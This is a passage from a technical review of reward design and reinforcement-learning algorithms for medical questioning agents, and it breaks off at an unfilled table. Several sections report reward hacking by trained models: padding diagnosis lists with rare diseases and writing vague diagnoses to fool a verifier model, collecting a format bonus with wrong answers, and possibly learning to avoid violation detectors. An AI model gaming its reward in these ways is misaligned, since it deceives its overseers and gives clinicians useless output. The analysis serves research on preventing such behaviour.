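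The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on MedQA for three sizes of Qwen3. TreePO is a simpler tree method that always splits in two and doesn't measure uncertainty.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 33.4 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| PPO, one value per token | 38.6 | 50.6 | 57.4 |
| PPO, one value per turn | 39.1 | 48.6 | 57.8 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 51.2 | 57.9 |
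| TreePO | 42.1 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| ATPO | 42.9 | 55.5 | 64.1 |

At 8B, ATPO beat GRPO by 6.2 points, and TreePO alone achieved almost two thirds of that gain. Comparing alternatives from a shared point therefore seems to matter more than choosing where to branch. On MedMCQA, TreePO scored higher than ATPO at this size, 54.7% to 53.7%, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Without a tree, a critic did not help much, since PPO did no better than GRPO on MedQA. Cao and colleagues write that giving PPO one value per turn helps "slightly but consistently", but it scored higher in only five of nine comparisons.

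ATPO also trained faster, although it uses extra computation on the critic. It reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.2 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for PPO and 4.9 for GRPO. With further training, PPO stopped improving, while GRPO and TreePO became so random that the runs crashed.

These results are good evidence that the agent gets better at the task, but weaker evidence that it asks better clinical questions. Cao and colleagues report a rising share of "effective" questions, meaning those the simulated patient can answer from its list of facts. An agent could raise that share by learning what exam writers usually include in a case. Accuracy hardly changed when Llama 3.3 70B played the patient, but that patient used the same kind of fact list.

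### Treating each turn as its own problem

Zhou and colleagues used preference pairs instead of advantages. They trained their model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to the same situation more likely relative to the worse one. They started from the hospital notes of 4,972 patients, each with one of ten conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and cellulitis. They used GPT-4o to turn the notes into dialogues for the initial training of a 7B model. The model then talked to a simulated patient, and the researchers added its most successful conversations to the training data.

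From this point they compared two approaches. In the whole-dialogue version, the model held 15 conversations per patient. Each conversation's score combined the share of the note's findings it uncovered with the accuracy of the diagnosis, minus a penalty for length. The researchers paired conversations that scored more than one standard deviation above the average with those more than one below, which gave 11,403 pairs. In the GRPO example, the conversation that scored 0.9 would form a pair with the one that scored 0.3, and the other two would go unused.

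In the single-turn version, the model writes a hidden summary of the conversation and a plan before every message. Training treats each message as a separate decision, with the summary as the model's memory. The model drafts ten candidates for each message. A question scores 1 if the patient's answer reveals a new finding from the note and 0 otherwise. A diagnosis scores the share of findings obtained so far, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the correct disease ranks lower on the model's list. Pairing the best candidates with the worst gave 95,811 pairs.

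| Version | Findings obtained (%) | Correct diagnosis first (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7 | 38.8 | 10.3 |
| Whole dialogues, before DPO | 39.2 | 62.8 | 15.8 |
| Whole dialogues, after DPO | 55.4 | 62.0 | 27.5 |
| Single turns, before DPO | 44.8 | 60.8 | 20.5 |
| Single turns, after DPO | 46.2 | 70.0 | 17.3 |

Training on whole dialogues almost doubled the number of turns and yielded many more findings, but it did not improve the agent's diagnoses. Training on single turns raised diagnostic accuracy by about 9 points and shortened the conversations. The hidden summary alone does not explain this gain, because before DPO the single-turn model was slightly less accurate than the whole-dialogue one. But the single-turn version also had eight times as many preference pairs and a different scoring rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more precise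 credit assignment.

Under the single-turn score, a diagnosis can never outscore a question that reveals a new finding, even when the diagnosis is already certain and the finding could not change it. The agent therefore learns to keep asking until its questions stop producing findings, which may be well after the answers have stopped affecting the diagnosis. The score also gives a question no credit for making a later question useful. ATPO's critic can in principle give such credit, because it predicts the result of the whole conversation.

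Zhou and colleagues also compared their model with a practising clinician and found similar performance, but on only 20 simulated cases. The training and the main test covered the same ten conditions, so it is unclear how well the questioning would carry over to other conditions.

### When conversations collapse into monologues

Training can also destroy the back-and-forth it is supposed to improve. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (Jeong, 2026) presents a training environment with more than 3,600 tasks in 10 clinical domains and 135 tools. During reinforcement learning, the agent's responses grew steadily longer and it used its tools less often, until its multi-turn interactions became long monologues. Ordinary GRPO reached good final accuracy on some benchmarks, but response lengths fluctuated widely and training took a long time to stabilize.

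Jeong attributes the collapse to giving a single reward at the end of a long sequence of decisions. GRPO's original formula could also contribute. It averages the update over all the tokens in an attempt, so a failed attempt that is twice as long receives half the penalty per token. Verma notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this bias towards length.

Jeong's remedy, TT-OPD, adds a training signal at every turn through distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher is a running average of the agent's own recent versions, so the method needs no larger model. The teacher also has information about the outcome that the agent lacks. According to Jeong's model card for one trained agent, which FriendliAI hosts, the signal keeps the agent close to the teacher in successful episodes and pushes it away in failed ones. TT-OPD had the best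 result on 10 of 18 benchmarks and beat the model without reinforcement learning by 3.9 percentage points on average. It also kept response length under control and sustained tool use.

On MedQA, with up to five turns of tool use, the card reports scores of 81.0% for the original Qwen3.5-9B, 83.7% for GRPO and 84.0% for TT-OPD. Distillation therefore added only 0.3 points to GRPO's accuracy, so its benefit would have to be mainly in stability. The trained agent's median message length was 187 characters, down from 206 before training, and it rarely repeated itself. But these figures do not show how much distillation contributed, because the card compares them with the original model rather than with GRPO, and the reward also included a term for length.

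The share of MedQA episodes that ended without any answer fell from 9.3% to 1.2%, which accounts for most of the improvement over the original model, according to the card. If unanswered episodes count as wrong and accuracy on the others did not change, the agent got about 37% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. It had learned to commit to an answer, often without knowing the right one. The card also says that the gain is not evidence of better use of retrieved information.

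## Rewarding the final diagnosis and charging for questions

Every algorithm in the previous section needs a reward to work with. The simplest is an outcome reward, a score for the final decision, minus a fixed charge for each question. Murphy and Saenz use this form in their simulated clinics:

R = U[μ][a] − c·n

Here μ is the patient's hidden condition, a is the action the agent commits to, n is the number of questions it asked and c is the charge per question, set at 0.03. U is a hand-written table of scores for each action in each condition. An agent that asks three questions and then takes an action that scores 0.90 receives 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81. The charge also discourages repetition without a separate rule, because a repeated question lowers the reward by 0.03 and reveals nothing new.

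### How the charge sets the stopping point

The agent should keep asking as long as it expects further answers to improve the final decision by more than they cost. In the worked example from the first section, one patient in ten has an emergency and the agent must choose between home and hospital. Suppose the agent can ask about three independent signs, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The best policy then depends on the charge:

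| Charge per question | Best policy | Average questions | Emergencies sent home | Well patients sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.042 | Ask two questions, and a third if the answers disagree | 2.3 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.042 to 0.096 | Stop after a first no. After a first yes, ask a second question, and a third if the second answer is no | 1.4 | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.096 to 0.228 | Ask one question | 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
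| Above 0.228 | Ask nothing and send everyone to hospital | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Raising the charge from 0.03 to 0.05 nearly quadruples the share of emergencies that the best policy sends home. An agent that behaves this way is maximizing the reward correctly, because at 0.05 the charge for a second check after a first "no" exceeds the expected gain in reward from asking. Choosing the charge therefore means deciding how many extra questions are worth asking to avoid one missed emergency.

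GRPO can distort this trade-off, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. If four attempts at a case all end in the same correct action, their rewards differ only by the charges for questions, and a charge of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a charge of 0.03. The same happens when all four attempts are equally wrong, and training then favours the attempt that gave up soonest, which could encourage premature commitment. The agent can learn that a question was worth asking despite the charge only from groups with both good and bad decisions. Leaving out the division would keep the charge in proportion, but it has the drawback described in the previous section.

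With a single charge for every action, a question about diet also costs as much as a scan. *EvoClinician* instead uses a table with a default cost for questions, a specific cost for each named test and a base cost for every turn. The costs are in normalised units because prices differ between countries, and users can substitute their own table.

Even without a penalty for each question, an agent can't keep asking forever. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent either requests another test or commits to a diagnosis, and it fails the case if it exceeds a maximum number of tokens. Such a limit acts as a penalty that is zero until the agent exceeds the limit, and then removes the whole reward.

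### DoctorAgent-RL

In *DoctorAgent-RL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine a score for the final answer with a reward for each question that the patient answers. They built their cases from three Chinese datasets of real doctor-patient conversations. After removing very short dialogues, they used DeepSeek-V3 to filter out meaningless exchanges and translate the rest into English, which left 8,086 dialogues for training and 2,082 for testing. Digestive diseases make up 62% of the test cases, while only 20 cases involve skin diseases.

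Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct plays the patient. Its hidden record combines what the real patient said with evidence that a model added to support the recorded diagnosis. The additions fill gaps where the original doctor asked too little, but they may also make the simulated patient fit the diagnosis better than the real one did.

The agent starts from the same 7B model. For its warm start, DeepSeek-V3 added reasoning to the doctor's questions in 1,000 randomly chosen dialogues, including hypotheses, an assessment of the evidence and alternative diagnoses. After three passes through these dialogues, the agent moved on to GRPO with groups of eight conversations. The reward for each conversation is the sum of three terms:

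| Term | Event | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final diagnosis and recommendation | 5 × (F1 of the diagnosis + F1 of the recommendation) |
| Information | The patient answers a question | +1 |
| Information | The patient refuses to answer | −2 |
| Compliance | The agent breaks the required question format | −2 |
| Compliance | The agent gives no diagnosis within the allowed turns | −5 |

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's words and the recorded text. If P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the record and R is the share of the record's words that the agent used, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A perfect diagnosis and recommendation together earn 10 points. An agent that gets five answers and one refusal, with an F1 of 0.5 for the diagnosis and 0.3 for the recommendation, earns 3 points for its questions and 4 for its diagnosis and recommendation, a total of 7.

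Feng and colleagues call the second term a reward for efficiency, but it increases with the number of questions the patient answers. Each answered question adds as much reward as raising the F1 of the diagnosis by 0.2, even if the agent was already certain of the diagnosis. Nine answered questions add almost as much as a perfect final answer. Asking a question increases the reward on average whenever the patient answers more than two questions in three. These rewards also go into one total for the conversation, so GRPO still cannot assign credit to the specific questions that earned them.

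The agent earns the point for any question the patient model answers, although according to the agent's prompt the question must also help the diagnosis. The patient model refuses a question if the agent has already asked it or if it is "unrelated to your chief complaint". The refusal rule could penalize some of the most valuable questions. In the lip-swelling case from the earlier sections, the decisive question is about a blood pressure pill, which a patient could easily consider unrelated to her lips. If the patient model refused to answer, the agent would lose 2 points for asking what a good clinician would ask.

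The reward does little to encourage stopping early, so the turn budget has to determine when the agent stops. Each training episode has a random limit of 2 to 10 turns, and the agent gets a reminder of how many remain. When Feng and colleagues trained with a fixed limit instead, the agent kept to that number of turns even when they later specified a different one.

For the evaluation, a larger Qwen model rated from 0 to 5 how closely each diagnosis and recommendation matched the record in meaning. The table shows the average of the two ratings, converted to a 100-point scale.

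| Model | Score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 6.3 |
| Warm start only | 47.4 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.4 | 5.8 |
| Both, with a fixed turn limit | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Both, with random turn limits | 53.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, without training on these cases | 49.4 | 3.8 |

Reinforcement learning added about 6 points with or without the warm start. Conversations became slightly shorter, even though each question earned a reward. The average fell from 9.0 turns to 8.6 after the warm start and from 6.3 to 5.8 without it. The penalty for refusals may have discouraged speculative questions, and after the warm start there was little room left to add turns. Feng and colleagues also report that "proactive questioning efficiency" rose by 36.7% over the original model. That closely matches the percentage increase from 6.3 to 8.6 turns, so the metric seems to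 measure how much the agent asks rather than how well.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better questions. None of these comparisons removes a term from the reward, so they don't show whether rewarding the agent for getting answers helped. The agent also trained on diagnoses and treatment advice from the same datasets as the test cases, so it could have learned what kind of advice these doctors usually give. GPT-4o had no such training and asked fewer than half as many questions. Giving each model the complete record would show how much of the gap remains when no questions are needed.

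The agent's diagnosis score rose from 47.3 to 58.9, and its recommendation score from 37.8 to 48.9. Allowing more turns raised the scores quickly at first, then slowly. Feng and colleagues attribute the slowdown to patients running out of useful information, which is plausible because each simulated patient has only a short description to draw on.

### Matching a diagnosis written in free text

Every outcome reward for diagnosis depends on a rule for deciding whether the agent's answer matches the record. Word overlap is a crude rule. If the record reads "viral pneumonia" and the agent writes "bacterial pneumonia", F1 is 0.5 and the agent earns 2.5 points, even though the two diseases need different treatment. "Heart attack" earns nothing if the record reads "myocardial infarction", although the terms mean the same thing.

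Feng and colleagues chose a fixed rule to prevent reward hacking, and it does penalize the agent for listing several diagnoses in the hope that one is right. If the recorded diagnosis is "gastritis", the answer "gastritis" has an F1 of 1, but "gastritis, gastric ulcer, reflux" has an F1 of 0.4 because most of its words are wrong. The reward for the recommendation is probably easier to exploit, since stock advice about rest and diet overlaps with many records. However, a model that compares meanings assigns the benchmark scores, so the agent cannot have earned them through word overlap alone.

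A language model can also do the matching during training. It recognises synonyms but has weaknesses of its own. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in pathology, where specialists diagnose disease from tissue samples. The agent, a 7B Qwen model, reads the patient's history and the microscope findings, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further laboratory tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis. A 32B verifier model compares the agent's list with the recorded diagnosis.

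The agent found two ways to exploit the verifier. It added rare diseases to its list in every case, which occasionally produced a match because the training data included some rare diseases. It also learned to give diagnoses broad enough to fit many diseases, which the verifier tended to accept. Both tricks raise the chance of a match without giving a doctor any useful information about the patient.

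The reward for the list is meant to favour short lists with the correct diagnosis near the top. If the correct diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the reward is

R_d = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)),

and it is zero if the diagnosis is missing. The setting τ controls how much the length of the list matters. Hua and colleagues use 0.8 before the test results arrive, when a broad list is reasonable, and 1.5 afterwards.

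| Position of the correct diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only entry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of five | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Second of five | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The formula discourages an agent from adding a second or third disease, but once the list has five entries, adding five more lowers the reward for a correct first entry by only about 0.001 at τ = 0.8. A correct guess far down the list also earns very little, but GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. If four attempts score the same except that one lists the correct diagnosis fifth of ten and the others miss it, that attempt earns less than 0.005 more than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives it an advantage of +1.73, so a reward for rank is not enough to discourage padded lists.

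### Penalizing impossible and vague diagnoses

Hua and colleagues added two checks to the verifier's instructions. The *conflict check* looks for a candidate that clearly contradicts the recorded diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, or a disease that doesn't exist. One such candidate cancels the reward for the whole list and subtracts 0.3. A five-candidate list with the correct diagnosis first would then score −0.3 instead of 0.71.

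The second check uses wrong but related diagnoses as negative examples. Many case reports list the alternatives that the original pathologists considered. If one of the agent's diagnoses matches both the correct diagnosis and most of these alternatives, the verifier applies the same penalty because the diagnosis is too vague. For example, the alternatives to Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that forms abnormal blood vessels, might include angiosarcoma and haemangioma. "Vascular tumour" fits all three, so the verifier would penalise it instead of counting it as a match.

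Both checks have gaps. An agent can still add many rare diseases without a penalty, because most of them are real and do not contradict the recorded diagnosis. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of alternatives, so the verifier has no negative examples for the other 60%. The verifier must also be fairly capable. A 7B version roughly halved the cost of judging but miscounted positions badly and made wrong judgements.

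Hua and colleagues tested the agent on 386 other cases. Three stronger models served as judges. None was the verifier used in training, but one, DeepSeek-R1, also produced the simulated test results. The table compares three versions of the rank-based reward with a reward that gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| Reward for the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis on first list (%) | Correct final diagnosis (%) | Average length of first list |
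|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.56 |
| Rank-based, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.66 |
| Rank-based, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.25 |
| Rank-based, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.39 |

With the simple reward, the agent filled nearly all ten places. Switching τ between the two stages shortened the first list by about two entries and raised final accuracy by almost 7 points. These results measure only the effect of the rank-based formula. Hua and colleagues did not report a comparison with and without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much the conflict check and the negative examples helped.

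The printed examples suggest that the trained agent still padded its lists of diagnoses. For a 96-year-old woman with Kaposi sarcoma on her eyelid, it listed ten possibilities, none of which was Kaposi sarcoma. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic lipoma". A lipoma is a benign fatty lump that does not spread, so the conflict check should catch this kind of entry.

The agent still got the final diagnosis right, with help from the simulated laboratory. It had requested PCR and FISH, two techniques for detecting genetic material, without saying what to look for. The simulator, which works from the correct diagnosis, reported both tests positive for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. An outcome reward would give the agent full marks even though it neither suspected the disease nor asked for HHV-8 testing.

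### Paying a bonus only for correct answers

Designers often add small rewards for good form, such as putting the answer in the right place. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, found that such a bonus can lead an agent to pursue the format instead of correct answers. Their agent answers difficult medical questions by searching the web, often with dozens of searches and page visits, rather than by questioning patients. When it received a format bonus whether or not its answer was correct, its format score rose steadily, while its correctness fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The agent had learned to collect the bonus by giving an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space.

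This happened even though the bonus was a small part of the total reward. GRPO helps explain why. If all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only in the format bonus, so the bonus determines every advantage in the group.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by *gating* the format bonus, so that only correct answers could get it. A correct answer gets 1.0 in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong one, and a wrong answer gets nothing. With this reward, correctness and format improved together. The agent learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. This is better than learning to format wrong answers neatly, but it makes very hard questions useless for training. They therefore removed questions that were too hard, along with those that were too easy. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised the agent's score on their medical benchmark from 52.2%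 to 55.7%.

The agent also became more efficient, even though the reward didn't penalize searching. On a Chinese web-search benchmark, it averaged 24 tool calls on questions it answered correctly, down from 28, and finished 73% of questions within its limits, up from 68%. The limits probably encouraged this, since an agent that runs out of space before answering gets no reward.

Subtracting penalties for bad form is less reliable. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two 3B models on medical exam questions and penalized answers without real reasoning and long passages before the section reserved for reasoning. Compared with training without them, the penalties cut the Qwen model's violation rate from 23% to 5% on similar questions and from 45% to 20% on a different set. They cut the Llama model's rate from 11% to 6% on similar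 questions but raised it from 32% to 36% on the different set. The same automatic detectors were used to apply the penalties and measure the violations, so even the improvements may partly reflect models learning to avoid the detectors.

Gating would be harder to apply to a reward for questions. If Feng and colleagues rewarded answered questions only when the diagnosis was correct, their agent could no longer earn points by prolonging a failed consultation. But it would also earn nothing for a question that uncovered the decisive fact if it then misinterpreted the answer.

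## Rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty

A process reward can credit a good question even if the agent then makes the wrong diagnosis. Most such rewards are meant to measure information gain.

### Entropy and the emergency example

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the patient may have any of several conditions, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

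Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and two equally likely conditions have an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693 nats. The information gain from an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The *expected* information gain of a question is the average gain over its possible answers.

In the worked example from the first section, one patient in ten has an emergency, and the question has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The entropy before asking is 0.325 nats.

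| Answer | Share of patients | Probability of an emergency afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27% | 33.3% | 0.637 | −0.311 |
| No | 73% | 1.4% | 0.072 | +0.253 |

The question reduces entropy by about 0.10 nats on average, but a "yes" nearly doubles the entropy because the agent was fairly sure that the patient was well and now has a serious doubt. A reward equal to the realised reduction would therefore penalise the agent when the answer reveals possible danger. Under this reward, the agent loses an average of 0.255 nats by asking emergency patients and gains 0.140 by asking well ones. Training favours the question only because well patients are nine times as common.

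One remedy is to reward the expected information gain, which is never negative. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) combines the expected gain of the first question with an outcome reward covering that question and the next two. Calculating the expected gain requires a probability for every possible answer.

Another remedy is to reward the change in the log-probability of the correct diagnosis. When an emergency patient says yes, the probability of the correct diagnosis rises from 0.1 to 0.333, so the reward is ln(0.333/0.1), or +1.20. When an emergency patient gives a misleading "no", the reward is −1.99. Averaged over all patients and answers, this reward also comes to 0.10 nats, but it is positive whenever the answer makes the correct diagnosis more likely. *A²TGPO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, describes a similar reward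 based on the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read evidence, takes the log-probabilities from a frozen reference model instead, so changes in the agent's confidence cannot affect the measurement.

### What the reductions add up to

Over a conversation of T questions, the reductions in entropy form a telescoping sum, in which everything but the first and last terms cancels:

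(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T.

Suppose a patient answers "yes" to three independent questions, each as accurate as the one above. The entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.637 nats, then falls to 0.617 and 0.302. The agent has raised the probability of an emergency from 10% to 91%, yet the total reduction is only 0.023 nats, because the agent is almost as uncertain at 91% as it was at 10%. A single "no" to the first question would have earned eleven times as much reward.

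An advantage of the telescoping sum is that the total reward can't exceed the initial entropy, however many questions the agent asks, whereas in *DoctorAgent-RL* every answered question adds another point. Ignoring negative reductions so that a "yes" carries no penalty would remove this limit. The reward for the three "yes" answers would rise from 0.023 to 0.334 nats, and an agent could earn more by becoming uncertain and then certain again.

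Murphy and Saenz add the realised reductions to their outcome reward:

R = U[μ][a] − c·n + λ(H₀ − H_T),

where λ is the weight of the information bonus. They write the bonus as a sum over turns and intend it to help the model identify which questions contributed to the decision. But their version of GRPO gives the whole conversation one score, so only the total matters. H₀ is the same for every attempt at a case and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The remaining term, −λH_T, rewards the agent for finishing with little uncertainty, whichever questions achieved it. To tell questions apart, the algorithm has to keep the reductions separate, as *CIGPO* does by attaching each one to the last token of its turn.

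### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide training is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change what the agent learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

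Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state s. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Riding towards the goal earns a bonus and riding away gives it back, so circling has no advantage. Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other kind of added reward for moving between states can change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

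An entropy bonus seems to fit this form. If the potential is −λH and there is no discount, F equals λ times the reduction in entropy. This potential depends on the agent's belief about the patient rather than the patient's true state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, by Eck, Soh and colleagues, had already extended shaping to beliefs to improve planning.

However, consultations end, and the final state needs special treatment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping changes the total reward of an episode with N steps by

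γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions affect the final potential but not the starting one. In Grześ's example, one ending earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another earns no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With little discounting, the agent learns to choose the ending with no reward. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode prevents this.

In a consultation, this correction would add λH_T to the bonus at the end. The total bonus would then be λH₀ whatever the agent asked, and GRPO would cancel it. With one score per conversation, a bonus guaranteed to preserve the best policy therefore has no effect on training. It can help only when the algorithm also assigns credit to individual turns.

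Murphy and Saenz keep the bonus and do not claim that it preserves the best policy. In effect, the bonus reduces the penalty for asking informative questions. At a weight of 0.2, the expected bonus for the first question in the emergency example is 0.02, which offsets two thirds of the 0.03 penalty. If the weight is too large, the agent asks too many questions.

### Information Gain Fine-Tuning

Murphy and Saenz can calculate entropy exactly in their simulated clinics. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) argues that true information gain cannot be computed directly for open-ended consultations, because nobody can define all the possible patient states and their probabilities. Other researchers have therefore used proxies based on the facts in a case record.

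In *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced Information Gain Fine-Tuning (IGFT) to train models to take the history of present illness, the part of a medical note that describes how the current problem began and developed. They used 350 short cases that doctors wrote for the Avey benchmark, which averaged 10 to 15 *clinical entities* per case, such as a symptom or its timing. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in ten-turn conversations.

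An entity counts as covered once the patient's reply contains its exact phrase, all its important words or something very close in meaning. At each turn, the doctor model drafts two questions, and GRPO favours the one with the higher reward. The system calculates this reward before the patient answers. For each uncovered entity, it estimates the probability p that the question will reveal it. The estimate is weighted 40% on similarity in meaning, 30% on a relevance score from GPT-4o-mini and 30% on matching keywords, and p must stay between 0.05 and 0.95.

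The formula treats every uncovered entity as a coin toss with an entropy of one bit, the unit for logarithms in base 2. The information gain is the sum, over all uncovered entities, of

1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entities in more important categories count for more. Because information gain alone could reward inappropriate questions, GPT-4o-mini also rates each question from 0 to 1 on information gathering, specificity, patient engagement, clinical relevance and comprehensiveness. This quality score has a weight of 0.3 in the reward.

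The printed formula is seriously flawed because it measures how predictable a question's effect is, not how much the patient is likely to reveal. A question earns 0.71 bits for an entity whether its chance of revealing it is 95% or 5%, and nothing if the chance is even. If 12 equally weighted entities are not yet covered, asking about the patient's favourite colour, with a 5% chance of revealing each, would earn about 8.6 bits. A question with a 95% chance of revealing one entity and a 5% chance of revealing each of the other 11 would earn exactly the same. The quality score would have to separate the useful question from the useless one.

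Verma and colleagues nevertheless report that both base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved. They tested the models on 48 new Avey cases and on 50 longer histories from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. GPT-4o-mini split each generated history and its reference into single statements and matched them. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of generated statements that were in the reference) and recall (the share of reference statements that were in the generated history).

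| Model | Avey | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.367 | 0.308 |
| Llama with IGFT | 0.384 | 0.336 |
| DeepSeek, original | 0.368 | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek with IGFT | 0.408 | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.372 | 0.304 |

Llama's improvement on Avey is small compared with the variation between runs, but the other improvements are more convincing. Their cause is less clear because Verma and colleagues do not report results for a model trained with only the information gain or only the quality score. GPT-4o-mini's ratings may therefore account for much of the improvement.

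F1 is also an odd measure of questioning. In one printed conversation, a 55-year-old woman has fatigue and tingling. The agent's second question reveals that she started a strict vegan diet a year ago, and its eighth reveals weakness and an unsteady gait. The resulting history contains all six reference statements but adds 20 others, so its F1 is only 0.375. The agent never asks about past illnesses or medicines, although the patient's record mentions diabetes, which can also cause tingling and numbness. This omission does not affect the score because the reference covers only the present illness.

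### How ProMed values a fact

IGFT sets the importance of an entity by its category. In *ProMed*, Ding and colleagues instead weight each fact by how much it helps the model answer the particular exam question. For any set S of facts, they define

v(S) = ln P(correct answer | question, S),

using the probabilities of the model in training. The difficulty is to divide the credit when facts depend on each other.

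Suppose a man has collapsed with very low blood pressure. He takes a nitrate for angina, and he took sildenafil an hour ago. For simplicity, suppose that neither fact alone raises v, but that both together raise it by 1, because the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If each question is rewarded by how much its answer raises v, whichever question the agent asks first earns 0 and the other earns 1. Scoring each fact on its own would give both questions 0.

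The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages a fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could arrive. Each drug comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 0.5. For n facts, the value of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n · C(n − 1, |S|)),

where the sum covers every set S without fact i, |S| is the number of facts in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. There are far too many sets to check, so Ding and colleagues sample random orders until the average settles, usually after 5 to 15. They recalculate the values as the model changes during training.

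They then convert the values into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^φᵢ / (e^φ₁ + … + e^φₙ).

After every reply, the model summarizes its understanding of the patient, and a fact-checking model identifies which facts the summary contains. The *Shapley information gain*, or SIG, of a question is the total weight of the facts new to the summary, minus the weight of any that have dropped out. These rewards telescope too, so the agent can't increase its total reward by forgetting a fact and learning it again.

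Converting the values to weights removes much of the difference between useful and useless facts. MedQA training cases have about 16 facts on average. If the two drugs have values of 0.5 and the other 14 facts have values of 0, each drug gets a weight of 9.5% and each useless fact gets 5.8%. Together, the useless facts account for 81% of the reward. Even a misleading fact, whose value is negative, gets a positive weight.

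Ding and colleagues also tested the ranking of facts by adding irrelevant ones, such as the patient's zodiac sign, to 100 cases. A relevant fact ranked first 96% of the time with Shapley values and 80% when they measured each fact alone. This supports averaging over the orders in which facts can be added, although irrelevant facts in real cases are harder to spot than a zodiac sign.

### How ProMed trains the agent

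The first stage creates conversations for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 plays the doctor, and a tree search explores different questions, guided by SIG and by whether the final answer is correct. For each case, the researchers keep the correct conversation with the highest total reward. On CMB, this produced correct conversations for 15,420 of 15,465 cases, compared with 11,227 when each case was attempted once. Some of the additional correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the search can try repeatedly until an answer is right.

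The second stage uses GRPO with four conversations per case. A correct answer is worth 4 points, and each question's SIG is multiplied by 2. To improve credit assignment, the answer receives 3 of its 4 points and the questions share the remaining point in proportion to their SIG.

Suppose an agent asks two questions with SIGs of 0.3 and 0.1, then answers correctly. The first question receives 2 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.35 points, the second receives 2 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45, and the answer receives 3. Each token gets its message's reward, which GRPO compares with the average over all tokens in the group. A question that reveals nothing receives 0, which is usually below that average, so training discourages it without an explicit penalty.

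The comparison can also discourage useful questions. If all four conversations are like this one and their messages are equally long, the average is 1.6, so even the better question gets a negative advantage. This pushes the agent to answer sooner on cases it already gets right, whether or not it needs the questions to do so.

### What the information reward added

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from *ProMed* with the percentages from answering immediately and from *ProMed*'s first stage followed by GRPO that rewards only correctness.

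| Base model | Test | Answering immediately | Correctness reward | ProMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
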